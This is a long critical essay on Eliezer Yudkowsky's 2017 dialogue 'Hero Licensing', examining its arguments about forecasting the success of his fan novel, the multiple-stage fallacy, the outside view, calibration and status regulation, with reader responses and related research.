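# Yudkowsky's "Hero Licensing" dialogue (2017): its arguments and the case against them

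## What the dialogue is and what happens in it

*Hero Licensing* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an imagined conversation about when a person may reasonably expect to do something much better than others have done it. Its test case is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (*Methods* from here on), an amateur novel set in J. K. Rowling's fictional world, which Yudkowsky wrote between 2010 and 2015 and published on FanFiction.Net. In the dialogue, the Yudkowsky of 2010 talks with a sceptic who thinks the story has almost no chance of great success.

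Yudkowsky is a decision theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems smarter than people to pursue the goals their operators intend. Before *Methods*, he spent about two years writing blog posts on how to reason well, many of which are now on the forum LessWrong.

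Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, then revised it and posted it three years later. GreaterWrong (2017), an alternative reader for LessWrong, dates the post to 21 November 2017 and puts the reading time at 52 minutes. Yudkowsky had just published a book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), and expected most readers to know him for his AI work or for *Methods*. He thought some of them might wonder how the book's ideas applied to either.

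He calls the dialogue a supplement to the book. It is not among the seven chapters listed in MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, or among the nine posts of the LessWrong version, which splits one chapter in two and adds a short conclusion. That conclusion, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, went up on 16 November, five days before the dialogue, and says the book is finished.

### The book behind the dialogue

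In his *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the book as a meditation on when one may rationally act as if one knew better than the leading experts. Yudkowsky's answer starts with share prices. If an amateur believes that Microsoft's shares will rise 5% over the next two months, he is betting that professionals have missed a mispriced share. Investment firms pay people with physics doctorates large sums to find such shares, and whoever finds an underpriced one can make money by buying it, which corrects the price. If the amateur can see the error, somebody has almost certainly removed it already. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky compares such a find to a $20 bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station and is probably fake or glued down.

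Most institutions have no such mechanism. Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which in his view was creating too little money. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. An outsider who spotted the mistake could not correct it, and could not profit from it because share prices already reflected it. So the mistake could last, and a careful reader of economics blogs could be right where the bank was wrong. The bank soon changed course, and Yudkowsky reports that real growth of 2.3% followed. He admits that he cherry-picked the case. One growth figure cannot separate the effect of the new money from the effects of everything else happening in Japan. He also later found that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism. At best, the episode shows an amateur choosing well between experts, which is a smaller feat than seeing something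 no expert had seen.

The dialogue uses the book's vocabulary throughout. A field is *adequate* if the people in it already do the valuable things that cost little. Yudkowsky thinks medicine often fails this test. The only treatment that had worked for his wife's severe winter depression was expensive, but he hung about 130 light bulbs around their home, and that worked too. A field is *inexploitable* for an outsider who cannot predictably do better in it, but it may still be inadequate. In a housing boom, for instance, many people may see that houses cost too much but cannot profit from this, because nobody can bet against an individual house.

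A forecaster who takes the *inside view* judges a project's chances from its details, while one who takes the *outside view* looks at how similar projects have turned out. The book mentions students who expected to finish their assignments ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier assignments. Their plans gave them the inside view, but their record would have given them a better forecast. The earlier assignments are the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the success rate in the outside view. Choosing this class is easy for assignments but harder for a first novel, which could be compared with all first novels, all fan fiction or the author's other projects.

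*Modest epistemology* is Yudkowsky's name for the view that one should hardly ever trust one's own reasoning over that of experts or the crowd. A modest critic would tell him that the Bank of Japan's governors surely had reasons he had not thought of. The software developer Hal Finney, whom he quotes, went further and adopted the average opinion of humanity as his default on most issues. LessWrong's *Modest Epistemology* distinguishes this view from humility, which means expecting to make mistakes, whereas modesty means concluding that one should lean heavily on the outside view. Yudkowsky opposes the view he is naming, and few people would accept its strong form. Even the friend who challenged Yudkowsky over Japan said that he himself rejected arguments of this kind.

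In a long comment under the book's conclusion, one reader found a gap in the thesis. Yudkowsky explains why society might leave a good idea untried, but an individual only has an idea that *looks* good, and needs to know how likely it is to be good given that nobody has tried it. By Bayes' rule, that depends on how common good ideas are among the promising-looking ones, which the book gives no way to estimate. If they are rare, testing promising ideas could be a losing bet even in a very inadequate world. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, and it is close to the question that the sceptic in the dialogue keeps asking.

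### The conversation

The dialogue is set in Redwood City, California, in a park that does not exist, according to the stage directions. *Eliezer-2010*, the author as he was when he began *Methods*, is working on his laptop. *Pat Modesto*, who knows him from his writing online, walks up and asks what he is doing with his life. A *Masked Stranger* looks on. He is a Yudkowsky from 2014 on a secret visit to the past, though he denies it. The fourth speaker, *Maude Stevens*, appears only in the last part.

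Eliezer-2010 gives a modest reason for writing fan fiction. His real project is a nonfiction book on rationality, which is going slowly, and he is writing the story in his off hours to find out whether all his writing has slowed down or only the book. The Stranger interrupts to say that Eliezer-2010 likes to justify a project by what it will contribute if events take a normal course, and so leaves out the unlikely, much larger successes. The Stranger adds that he would not spend time on a story at all unless he thought it might surpass all earlier work in some respect that mattered to him, and Eliezer-2010 concedes this.

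He hopes to surpass the way fiction treats intelligent people. He complains that most authors signal genius with surface features, such as a knowledge of many languages, a feeling of alienation or, in films, a British accent. These have nothing to do with making good choices or good predictions. He takes an argument from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge for why truly intelligent characters are hard to write. Anyone who knows exactly where an excellent chess player would move must be at least as good at chess, because they could make that move themselves. For the same reason, an author will struggle to write a character who reasons better than the author does. Eliezer-2010 thinks that most authors do not even try, because they do not respect their geniuses enough to imagine being one.

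Pat asks how any of this helps to save the world, which he takes to be Eliezer-2010's larger purpose. Eliezer-2010 answers that fiction conveys experiences, whereas nonfiction conveys facts. He worries that his two years of blogging have passed on too little actual skill, and he hopes that readers who share a character's inner experience of trying to be rational will pick up things he cannot easily put into an essay. He offers only thin evidence for this, which is that A. E. van Vogt's novel *The World of Null-A* inspired him as a child and that Robert Heinlein's stories inspired many scientists and engineers. Inspiring readers is not the same as passing on a skill, and Pat reasonably objects that van Vogt is an exceptional case.

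Pat asks what the outside view would say, and Eliezer-2010 tries to leave, but the Stranger makes him stay. Pat's reference class is the average story with a rational character. Eliezer-2010 replies that he is not writing an average story and that he is already outside any class Pat might put him in, though he adds that this does not guarantee success. The Stranger then describes how well *Methods* will be doing by the start of 2014 and asks how likely that is. Eliezer-2010 says about 10%, while Pat says 0.1% and considers that generous.

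Pat, who knows the Harry Potter fan community well, asks whether Eliezer-2010 has written any Harry Potter fan fiction before, whether he has consulted any of its leading authors and whether he can name any of its awards. The answer each time is no. The Stranger adds that Eliezer-2010 has not read books four to six and has only watched the films. When Pat asks what writing achievements could justify the 10%, Eliezer-2010 accuses Pat of demanding to see a "hero license", the standing that a person must show before others will let them attempt something ambitious. Pat calls this an ad hominem.

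In the second part, Pat and Eliezer-2010 argue about how to estimate the book's chances of success. Pat tries counting competitors, then multiplying together the probabilities of everything that has to go right. Eliezer-2010 calls the multiplication a rhetorical trick. He admits that his own number comes from an intuition he cannot pass on, because he knows the book he has in mind and Pat does not. To Pat, this sounds like the excuse of a crackpot with a new theory of physics. Neither persuades the other, and Eliezer-2010 ends by objecting to the whole exercise. He says such questions draw his attention away from the story and onto himself, and that once he has defended a decision, he will find it harder to change.

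In the third part, Pat says Eliezer-2010 might well make an important contribution to "Friendly AI", an older name for alignment, because hardly anyone works on it, while thousands of authors compete to write Harry Potter fan fiction. Maude, a passer-by who calls herself the true voice of modesty, finds this ridiculous. She counts every machine learning expert and professor at a leading university as competition in AI, so she thinks the fan fiction must be the easier task.

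The Stranger stops time with a snap of his fingers and explains why Pat and Maude object to different things. Pat knows the pecking order among fan fiction authors and takes offence when it is challenged. Maude doesn't know that order but feels the importance of the alignment problem, so she takes offence at claims about that instead. The Stranger describes an "Adequate World" in which capable people have done serious technical work on alignment since the 1960s and an outsider could not hope to find a gap. When time restarts, Maude in effect argues that the real world is like this, and she switches to a new argument whenever one fails. She has already argued that researchers in neighbouring fields have the problem covered. Now she suggests that grant-makers have studied it and found it to be a pseudo-problem, and then that they plan to fund it at a better moment. Eliezer-2010 concludes that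 she cannot allow any important problem to be visibly neglected, because then somebody as unimpressive as he is could know about it.

He says that it feels better to understand what is going on. The Stranger answers that this, too, is a trap, because people who need an elaborate theory to justify seeing the obvious will keep elaborating it to reassure themselves. He advises anyone who must ignore someone's advice to do it without building up big reasons why they may, so that they can more easily change their mind and take the advice later. This warning is odd at the end of a long dialogue made up largely of such reasons. Yudkowsky seems to know this, since the Stranger's last lesson is that he never said these things to himself. The Stranger then turns on his heel three times "and was never there".

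### One author, and a divided audience

Yudkowsky wrote Pat's lines as well as his own. In an aside, the Stranger remarks that none of Pat's questions crossed his mind in 2010, and that he asks them now only because he is writing the character. Later, Pat doubts that Eliezer-2010 could pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by stating Pat's position well enough to be mistaken for someone who holds it. The Stranger smiles and says he would do pretty well. He may be right, but no actual sceptic had a chance to improve Pat's case. Yudkowsky also knew by 2014 that *Methods* had found a large audience, so he could make Pat as confident as he liked. The arguments on both sides may still be good, but the fact that Pat loses is not evidence for either side.

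LessWrong's first readers disagreed about how good the dialogue was as writing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it better reasoned and more fun than all but the first few chapters of the book. He suspected that it held what Yudkowsky had meant to say all along, and that the book's milder examples were there to earn him the right to say it. A reader with the username Raemon got bored about halfway through and guessed that the people who most needed the ideas would close the browser indignantly. Another could not come close to finishing. A third was also bored, but realised afterwards that he had never honestly estimated the chances that his own creative ideas would succeed, and began to do so. One reader of both works said the book had done much more to change how he evaluated projects.

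The post has since received 241 points on the forum, more than any other post from that November, including the book's chapters that appeared that month. The dialogue originally had no breaks, but it was later divided into three numbered parts because readers complained about its length and said they kept losing their place.

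## How Pat and Eliezer estimate the chance of success

Pat puts the chance of success at 0.1% and Eliezer-2010 puts it at 10%, but they define success somewhat differently. The Stranger describes a specific outcome in which *Methods* is the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on FanFiction.Net, with at least 15 million page views, several fan translations, and readers who think it the best book they have ever read. Eliezer-2010 points out that a scenario this detailed is unlikely to come true exactly as described, so his 10% covers every outcome he would value at least as highly. Pat's 0.1% is the chance that the story ranks first. Eliezer-2010 might be satisfied with a second-place story that taught many readers to think better, while Pat would count it as a failure. This difference explains some of the hundredfold gap between their estimates, but hardly all of it.

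### Counting the rivals

Pat starts from the 500,000 stories. He applies Sturgeon's law, the saying that 90% of everything is rubbish, which leaves 50,000. He calls nine-tenths of those uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious rivals. He grants that Eliezer-2010 can reach the top tenth of this pool if he tries reasonably hard. That would make Eliezer one of 500 authors, with a 1-in-500 chance of being the best. Other sites host fewer but better stories, so Pat lowers the figure to 1 in 1,000.

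Eliezer-2010 agrees that if someone picks one of 500,000 stories at random, odds of 500,000 to 1 against its being the most reviewed are not too extreme. The weak point is the division by 500, which treats his story as no more promising than the other 499. That would be right for lottery tickets, to which Pat compares the story, but Pat has read Eliezer-2010's earlier fiction and knows that he plans something unlike the existing top stories. Pat mentions the plan only to say that he has generously not counted it against Eliezer-2010.

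The Stranger says he is trying not to cry at the thought of a world with 1,000 other stories as good as *Methods*. This is an unfair reply to Pat. His argument needs 1,000 authors whose prospects look equal beforehand, but their books can still turn out very unequal, just as 1,000 runners can each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning a race without all tying. But the joke does show where Pat and Eliezer differ. Eliezer-2010 thinks the story in his head would have few equals if he managed to write it, so much of his uncertainty is about the writing, and Pat's count leaves that out.

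Eliezer-2010 gives a better reply later. He has already read the fan stories with the best reputations and knows how good they are, so he learns little more from the number of people who tried to write them. A high jumper who can see the bar does not need to know how many others have failed to clear it. But this reply works only for stories that already exist. Other people would write more over the next four years, and a larger community would produce more of them. Quality alone also doesn't decide which story gets the most reviews. Readers have to find the story first, which is partly why Pat asks about awards and recommendation sites.

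### Multiplying the steps

Pat then asks which factors matter most. Eliezer-2010 names five: whether he can keep up his enthusiasm, whether he can write fast enough, whether the story will be as good as he imagines, whether he will learn as he goes, and how readers will react. Pat puts numbers on the first four and multiplies them:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05

Pat presents this 5% as a refutation, since it is already below 10% and he has not yet counted the readers' reaction. He does not notice that it is fifty times his own earlier figure. To get back down to 0.1%, he would have to put the chance of a good enough reaction from readers at 2%. That would mean the story almost always fails even when Eliezer-2010 stays enthusiastic, writes quickly, produces the book he imagined and learns from his mistakes. Pat may believe something like this, because he scoffs at the idea of marketing formal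 epistemology to Harry Potter fans, but he never defends such a number.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, describes three errors that commonly spoil calculations of this kind, and Eliezer-2010 accuses Pat of all three. To begin with, the factors depend on one another. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given the first*. An author who is still enthusiastic after two years is more likely to have been writing fast, and one who has written a lot has had more chances to learn. Suppose that Eliezer-2010 has an 80% chance of staying enthusiastic, as Pat assumed. Given that, suppose he has a 70% chance of writing fast enough, then a 40% chance of realising his idea, and then an 80% chance of learning what he needs:

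0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.18

If readers then responded well 56% of the time, the result would be Eliezer-2010's estimate of 10%. These figures are invented and no better founded than Pat's, but they show how much small changes in each factor affect the result.

Pat also assumes that everything on the list has to go right. Eliezer-2010 answers that he could win an audience early, lose his writing speed and still have a large impact. Authors can also try harder, or repair what has gone wrong. By multiplying the probabilities, Pat counts all such cases as failures.

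The remaining error is that people tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about, so a questioner can push the product down by asking about more steps. The Stranger thinks that four factors, let alone ten, are enough to turn the answer to most real-world questions into "no". He exaggerates the effect of four. If each step gets 50%, four steps give 6% and ten give 0.1%. To reach 10%, four steps need to average 56% and ten need to average 79%. Someone who avoids high probabilities can go badly wrong with a long list, but Pat's list was short.

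Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks Silver had not imagined how much his opinion of Trump would change if Trump got that far. This is plausible, but the comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because traders knew how Trump had passed the first four stages and by what margins, which nobody could have known in August.

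Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. He called Kaufman's long list of steps a "ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, and several commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that he had not shown where Kaufman went wrong. One of them criticized how Kaufman handled the later steps. His figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful field, which would make most of the later steps more likely too. It is hard to make every such adjustment across some thirty steps.

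These are good reasons to multiply carefully, but Eliezer-2010 wants to abandon the method. He says it has no role in honest conversation, and the Stranger does not think it worth repairing. Another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time". That is only one person's memory, but those forecasters had shown that they could predict well. Yudkowsky writes that he has never used this style of reasoning, so he has no results of his own to compare with theirs.

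*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing alternative routes to success can inflate an estimate, just as listing required steps can lower it. If a critic lists 100 required steps and nobody will give any of them more than a 99% chance, the overall chance of success comes out at 37% or less. An enthusiast can reach an estimate of 63% or more by listing 100 independent routes, if nobody will give any of them less than 1%.

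### The unpacking studies

Eliezer-2010 cites a paper as evidence that the choice of categories can steer people's answers, then describes an experiment with car mechanics that comes from a different study. The paper he cites is *The unpacking effect in evaluative judgments* by Van Boven and Epley (2003), which concerns judgments of how good or bad something is rather than how probable it is. The experiment with mechanics comes from *Fault Trees*, an older study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978).

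Fischhoff and his colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". One group of experienced mechanics saw the full diagram and estimated how many breakdowns in 100 came from each branch. Another group saw a version with three main branches missing. The second group should have counted all the breakdowns from the missing branches under "all other problems", but their figure for that category rose only half as much as it should have. College students also failed to allow for what was missing.

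The researchers also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was presented as two separate branches. Eliezer-2010 describes this effect, but he says that mechanics gave the separate categories a "much greater" total. The main result for the mechanics was about omissions, and adding detail to the diagram had only small effects. He has the right idea but mixes up the findings and overstates them.

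These findings also differ from Pat's calculation, because a car can fail to start for any one of several reasons, while Pat lists steps that must all go well. But every step is also a way to fail, so a critic who lists steps is splitting failure into its parts. Tversky and Koehler (1994) found in *Support Theory* that people judge a hypothesis more probable when its description is split into parts, or "unpacked", and less probable when the alternative is. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". People may have taken the list as a hint, so Tversky and Koehler also asked people to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children equalled the last digit of the respondent's own phone number. The digit could not be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up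 to more than 100%.

The effect does not appear in every experiment. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the listed examples were of their category, and their results contradicted support theory's prediction. More recently, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) called the effect robust and reported that people gave higher estimates of a journey's carbon emissions when the description was unpacked.

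So a list of possible failures can make success look less likely, but the lower estimate isn't necessarily less accurate. In the mechanics' case, the people with the shorter list overlooked real causes. Pat himself suggests that unpacking may correct for people's usual optimism about their plans. Eliezer-2010 replies by changing the subject to alternative routes.

### Ten percent from betting odds

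Eliezer-2010 reached his own figure by asking himself which bets he would accept, not by combining factors. He would stake $1 on success to win $20, a bet that makes money on average if the chance of success is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. He would be nervous about risking $4 to win $1 by betting against success, which loses money on average if the chance is above 1 in 5, or 20%. He then took roughly the geometric mean of the two odds, the square root of 20 × 4, which gives odds of about 9 to 1 against, or a 10% chance. Even his lower limit of about 5% is nearly fifty times Pat's estimate.

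The Stranger calls this "pulling numbers out of your ass", but thinks it can work for someone who practises on questions whose answers soon become known. He once found puzzling notes on a whiteboard at home and guessed that they were about a video game. He started at 90%, lowered this to 75% in case there was another explanation, and then learned that he was right. Another time, he gave odds of 5 to 1 against two television characters having sex, and they did. He tries to adjust a little after each result.

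Eliezer-2010's main evidence for his calibration is a test from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. For each of ten questions, he had to give a range that he was 90% sure contained the true answer, and exactly one range missed. One miss is the expected number, but ten questions provide only weak evidence. A perfectly calibrated person would miss at most one about 74% of the time, and someone whose "90%" ranges contained the truth only 75% of the time would do as well about 24% of the time. The test is better at ruling out severe overconfidence, because someone whose ranges were right only half the time would score this well about 1% of the time.

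It also tested him on questions whose answers he had no stake in, whereas he very much hoped that his story would succeed. A person can be well calibrated about general knowledge and still be too hopeful about their own projects.

Pat objects that training reduces overconfidence without removing it. Eliezer-2010 answers that this is true of the average person, but that he has practised more than the subjects of those studies and then checked the result. The Stranger adds that a 1997 study by Keith Stanovich and Richard West found 88% of participants overconfident and could not show overconfidence in the other 12%. He takes the figure from a blog post by Sarah Constantin. Eliezer-2010 concludes that he only has to be as free of overconfidence as the top 10% of college undergraduates. But failing to find overconfidence in someone does not show that they are well calibrated, and some overconfident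 people will do well on a short test by luck. The figure makes good calibration seem possible, which is enough to answer Pat's general doubt, but it is not evidence that Eliezer-2010's 10% estimate of success is right.

Several readers defended Pat in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, and one asked whether Pat was poorly calibrated. The dialogue doesn't show that he is. If 1 in 1,000 such authors succeeds, someone who gives each of them a 0.1% chance is perfectly calibrated. But those forecasts wouldn't distinguish the most promising author from the least, so even if Pat is well calibrated, his forecasts would not be very useful to an author deciding whether to go on. Eliezer-2010 claims that he can judge his own book's chances better than this, and the dispute is about whether he can.

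### How much weight the outside view deserves

The outside view has its best support in cases like that of the students in Yudkowsky's book, who had their own record on very similar assignments. Pat uses such a record once, when he recalls that Eliezer-2010 took a full year to write a much shorter story, *Three Worlds Collide*. He was right to worry about how long *Methods* would take. Eliezer-2010 is disappointed to hear that it will still be unfinished in 2014, and concludes that he must have slowed down. Pat has no similarly close record for estimating whether the whole project will succeed.

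In his *Book review* of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Peter McCluskey accepts that people misuse the outside view but says that Yudkowsky goes "a bit overboard" in attacking it. Yudkowsky argues in the book that the outside view fails in new situations, where there may be no similar cases or no clear way to choose among them. Against this, McCluskey quotes Tetlock, who says in *Superforecasting* that nothing is completely unique and that the best forecasters search creatively for comparisons even when an event seems unique. Tetlock also tells forecasters to balance the inside and outside views, while McCluskey says that Yudkowsky treats them as opponents. McCluskey is surely right in thinking that Tetlock knows more about forecasting than Yudkowsky.

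Neither speaker in the dialogue tries to strike such a balance. One way would be to start with Pat's 1 in 1,000 and ask what it would take to reach 10%. The odds against success would have to fall from 999:1 to 9:1, a factor of 111. So Eliezer-2010 would need evidence 111 times as likely to turn up if the story was going to succeed as if it was not. Pat has already counted Eliezer's general writing ability, so the evidence has to come from something else.

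One reader thought that Pat had overlooked important evidence: Eliezer-2010 is already writing and feels that it is going well. If a physicist said he could probably solve a famous problem if he tried, this reader would be very sceptical. But if the physicist had a solution clearly in mind, was making good progress on the details and gave himself a 10% chance, the reader would move most of the way towards that figure. Another reader replied that anyone can say their work is going well, and the first answered that not everyone does. This is a fair reason for Pat to raise his estimate, though probably not by a factor of 111, since many authors must enjoy writing the opening chapters of stories that few people go on to read.

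Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, would give even less weight to how the project looks from the inside. He argues that in nearly all cases a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. In his main example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, an equally good judge, is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. If Adam then moved back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves convinced him, he would be counting the leaves twice, since his 80% already took them into account.

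Lewis adds that the average of many guesses is usually more accurate than a single guess. If people's errors are largely independent and scatter around the truth, the average of 100 guesses will have about a tenth of the typical error of one. But if everyone underrates unusual projects for the same reason, the average will be too low, and adding more people won't correct it.

Lewis's rule supports Pat only in part, because if he and Eliezer-2010 are equally good judges, both of them should change their estimates. The average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, which is fifty times Pat's figure and half of Eliezer-2010's. Averaging their odds geometrically, as Eliezer-2010 does with his two bets, would give about 1%. Pat never offers to raise his estimate to either figure. He could say that he is the better judge because he knows the fan community, and Lewis does give more weight to people with more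 expertise. But Eliezer-2010 knows the book, so it is unclear which of them should defer to the other.

Lewis also advises people who think they know something the experts do not to predict what the experts would believe after seeing the evidence, allow for their own bias in favour of that evidence, and then test the prediction by making the evidence public. Eliezer-2010 could have shown some chapters to the leading fan authors whom Pat mentions, but he says he never thought of it. At the start of the dialogue, he covers the screen when Pat asks to look at it.

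## The charge that Pat is guarding a status order

Pat also asks what Eliezer-2010 has written that could justify a 10% chance of producing the most reviewed Harry Potter fan story. Pat thinks *Three Worlds Collide* is Eliezer's best work and knows that the award-winning author Peter Watts praised it, but doesn't think it is as good as the best fan stories. Eliezer-2010 offers no other work. He says Pat is "demanding to see my hero license" because the plan exceeds his current standing. Pat objects that this is an ad hominem and doesn't answer the question.

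Pat is right, because his motives don't affect whether Eliezer-2010's past work supports the number. But the charge could still matter to an author, because if people judge a project's chances mainly by the proposer's rank, their discouragement is weak evidence about the project.

### How a probability becomes an offence

Eliezer-2010 begins with a milder theory. He thinks his critics have read too many novels whose heroes carry a legendary sword, or that they imagine Einstein with his present prestige and forget he was once a patent examiner. If so, they are just mistaken about what future success looks like beforehand. He also assumes that status is a reward for serving one's tribe, so nobody should mind if he tries to serve it without claiming credit in advance.

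The Stranger tells him that most people's feelings don't work this way. They feel that a person needs a certain amount of status before reaching for more, and that a good chance of doing something great already carries some status. In Pat's eyes, a newcomer to the fan community lacks the rank to claim a 10% chance of writing its most popular story, so stating the number is an offence. Trying is also an offence, because it implies that the chance isn't tiny. Pat responds with a put-down, in this case a very low estimate. Eliezer-2010 asks whether the effort he intends to make matters. The Stranger says it can't, because anyone could promise effort, and then nobody could put down pretenders.

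Yudkowsky calls this impulse *status regulation* in the seventh chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that status is scarce, and that letting someone take a lot of it is like letting them take your bag of carrots. A put-down that a clever talker could argue away would not protect your status.

He says he lacks this impulse, and compares himself to an asexual person, who can enjoy friendship and cuddling without feeling sexual desire. Someone the dialogue calls *status-blind* can still envy a nice car or want respect, but does not directly feel other people's place in the pecking order. Yudkowsky admits he still doesn't know what the feeling is like, so he is describing Pat's main motive from the outside. This makes the Stranger's confidence that he could pass for Pat less convincing.

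One reader who did feel status in this way found the description accurate. To this reader, a senator in full regalia seems more impressive than the head of a local anarchist group, and the resulting deference is hard to notice. Another reader doubted that Yudkowsky was blind to status at all. This reader argued that people don't notice status when they agree about it, and that Yudkowsky had once written that the successful people he met at an event seemed visibly smarter than average and even "more alive". On this view, he has the usual reflexes but gives status to different people. These accounts all rely on introspection, so they can't settle which description is right.

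### The signs that Pat cares about rank

At first, Eliezer-2010 is surprised that Pat objects to the fan fiction. He expected people to find a different part of the Stranger's scenario absurd, in which an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist reads *Methods* and comes to MIRI's workshops. Most people don't consider fan fiction prestigious, but when Pat starts asking about awards and recommendation sites, Eliezer-2010 realises that Pat belongs to a community that does.

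Pat later says that Nonjon, a respected fan author, might have a 1-in-10 chance of writing the most reviewed story, and that the novelist Neil Gaiman might have a 2-in-3 chance. The Stranger remarks that Pat's estimates closely follow how respectable each person is, but they also follow how well each person has written. Nonjon's *A Black Comedy* is one of the most admired stories in the genre, and he is well placed among the people who review and recommend such stories. Gaiman's name alone would bring in readers. The dialogue never has Pat judge a prominent fan who writes badly or an unknown who has shown him an excellent manuscript, so we can't tell from his estimates whether he is judging by rank or by ability.

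The better evidence is Pat's reaction when he learns that Eliezer-2010 hasn't read all of Rowling's books and looks up missing facts on a fan wiki. Pat admits to "a certain sense of indignation" on behalf of Rowling and the best fan writers. The Stranger had said Pat would think this fact tremendously relevant to predicting failure. The Stranger then draws a good distinction between reading to show respect for a field and reading to learn what one needs to advance it. He says only the second is necessary for success, though he grants that showing respect can help with gatekeepers.

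But Pat's estimate was 0.1% before he heard about the unread books, and he gets the same figure when he works it out afterwards. He is offended, but the offence doesn't visibly change his estimate.

### Pat, Maude and reasoning backwards

Yudkowsky uses the disagreement between Pat and Maude as a test case for the status theory. Pat thinks alignment is the easier of Eliezer-2010's two ambitions, while Maude thinks the fan fiction is. The Stranger says that each takes offence only at the ambition they feel has prestige. He adds that Pat would probably feel alignment had more prestige if he believed the long-term future depended on it, even if he knew the same facts about the problem.

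Pat's ranking has a simpler explanation, however. He is comparing coming first in a crowded field with making one useful contribution in a nearly empty one. When Maude counts every computer scientist as a rival in alignment, he replies that this is like counting Stephen King as a rival in fan fiction because King could decide to write some. Someone who didn't care about either hierarchy could reason the same way.

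Eliezer-2010 thinks Pat's conclusion is wrong because Pat ignores the difficulty of the work. A result in alignment has to turn an informal problem into exactly the right formal one, while many different books could succeed. He therefore agrees with Maude's conclusion but not with her arguments. Yudkowsky wrote both characters to fit the Stranger's explanation, but an experimenter could test it by giving two groups the same facts about a field's size and difficulty, changing only how important the field sounds, and asking each group to estimate an outsider's chances.

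The charge fits Maude better than Pat, because her reasons keep changing. She first says that people who study machine ethics or technological unemployment are already working on alignment. Eliezer-2010 replies that their work does not help anyone specify goals that would still give good results when a system can search far more strategies than people can check. Next she says that grant-makers have judged alignment to be a pseudo-problem. He answers that the most widely used undergraduate textbook on AI discusses it and that researchers disagree about how serious it is. When she suggests that funders are wisely waiting for a better moment, he asks where their analyses are, since funders at a hundred organisations would have had to reach the same conclusion without leaving a written record.

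According to the Stranger, Maude starts from the feeling that somebody like Eliezer-2010 cannot know better than respected institutions, then works out what the world would have to be like for that to be true. She therefore has to believe that the grant-makers are competent. Similarly, someone who feels that Eliezer-2010 ranks too low to outguess the European Central Bank has to believe that the bank does its job well, even though its decision-makers don't earn huge bonuses when Europe's economy improves.

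Eliezer-2010 notices that Maude doesn't need to believe the world is adequate. She only needs the field to be inexploitable, for instance because funders neglect alignment for bad reasons and nobody can make progress without their money. The Stranger replies that believing in an adequate world protects the hierarchy more completely and requires less knowledge of economics. That may be true, but it is another guess about what Maude is thinking.

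Maude's switching between arguments does not show that she is reasoning backwards from status either. The Stranger himself describes an economist who hears of a simple scheme for doubling one's money every year in Microsoft shares. The economist "quite reasonably" looks for the flaw. If the first flaw he suspected wasn't there, he would be right to look for another, because he has strong independent reasons to think such schemes fail. Maude has no comparable reason to trust grant-makers, who lose nothing if they overlook an important problem. Her mistake is being so confident without such a reason, and she could make that mistake whatever she felt about Eliezer-2010's rank.

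She also misses a better argument that one reader supplied. Academics dismiss countless ideas on sight, such as the idea that slapping oneself with a three-day-old haddock cures cancer, because they could not carefully refute them all. If they dismissed alignment the same way, they would have produced no secret analyses and left no paper trail. But their silence would then be only weak evidence against alignment, since hardly anyone would have examined it.

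### Refuting Pat and diagnosing him

Yudkowsky opens his seventh chapter with a rule that bears directly on Pat's complaint, which is that one should show an idea is wrong before explaining which bad habits of thought led people to believe it. For example, someone arguing against the view that the Sun goes round the Earth should first explain how we know that it doesn't. He follows this rule in the chapter, having already spent much of the book criticising modest epistemology on its merits.

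Eliezer-2010 tells Pat that he has a status hierarchy in his mind as soon as Pat asks about awards, and accuses him of demanding a hero license before they have begun to argue about Pat's arithmetic. Readers of the book have already seen the general case against modesty, but that case doesn't show whether this author's earlier stories support a 10% estimate. Eliezer-2010 treats Maude more fairly, answering each of her arguments on its merits. But the Stranger explains her motives only while time is stopped, so she never gets a chance to dispute his explanation.

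Eliezer-2010 eventually gives something like an answer to Pat's question. He says one hidden purpose of his blog posts was to serve as an "earnest-token" for the techniques he could not put into words. If readers found the techniques he did explain impressive, they would have some reason to trust him about the rest. This is a reasonable appeal to past work, but it also makes it hard to object to Pat for asking about past work.

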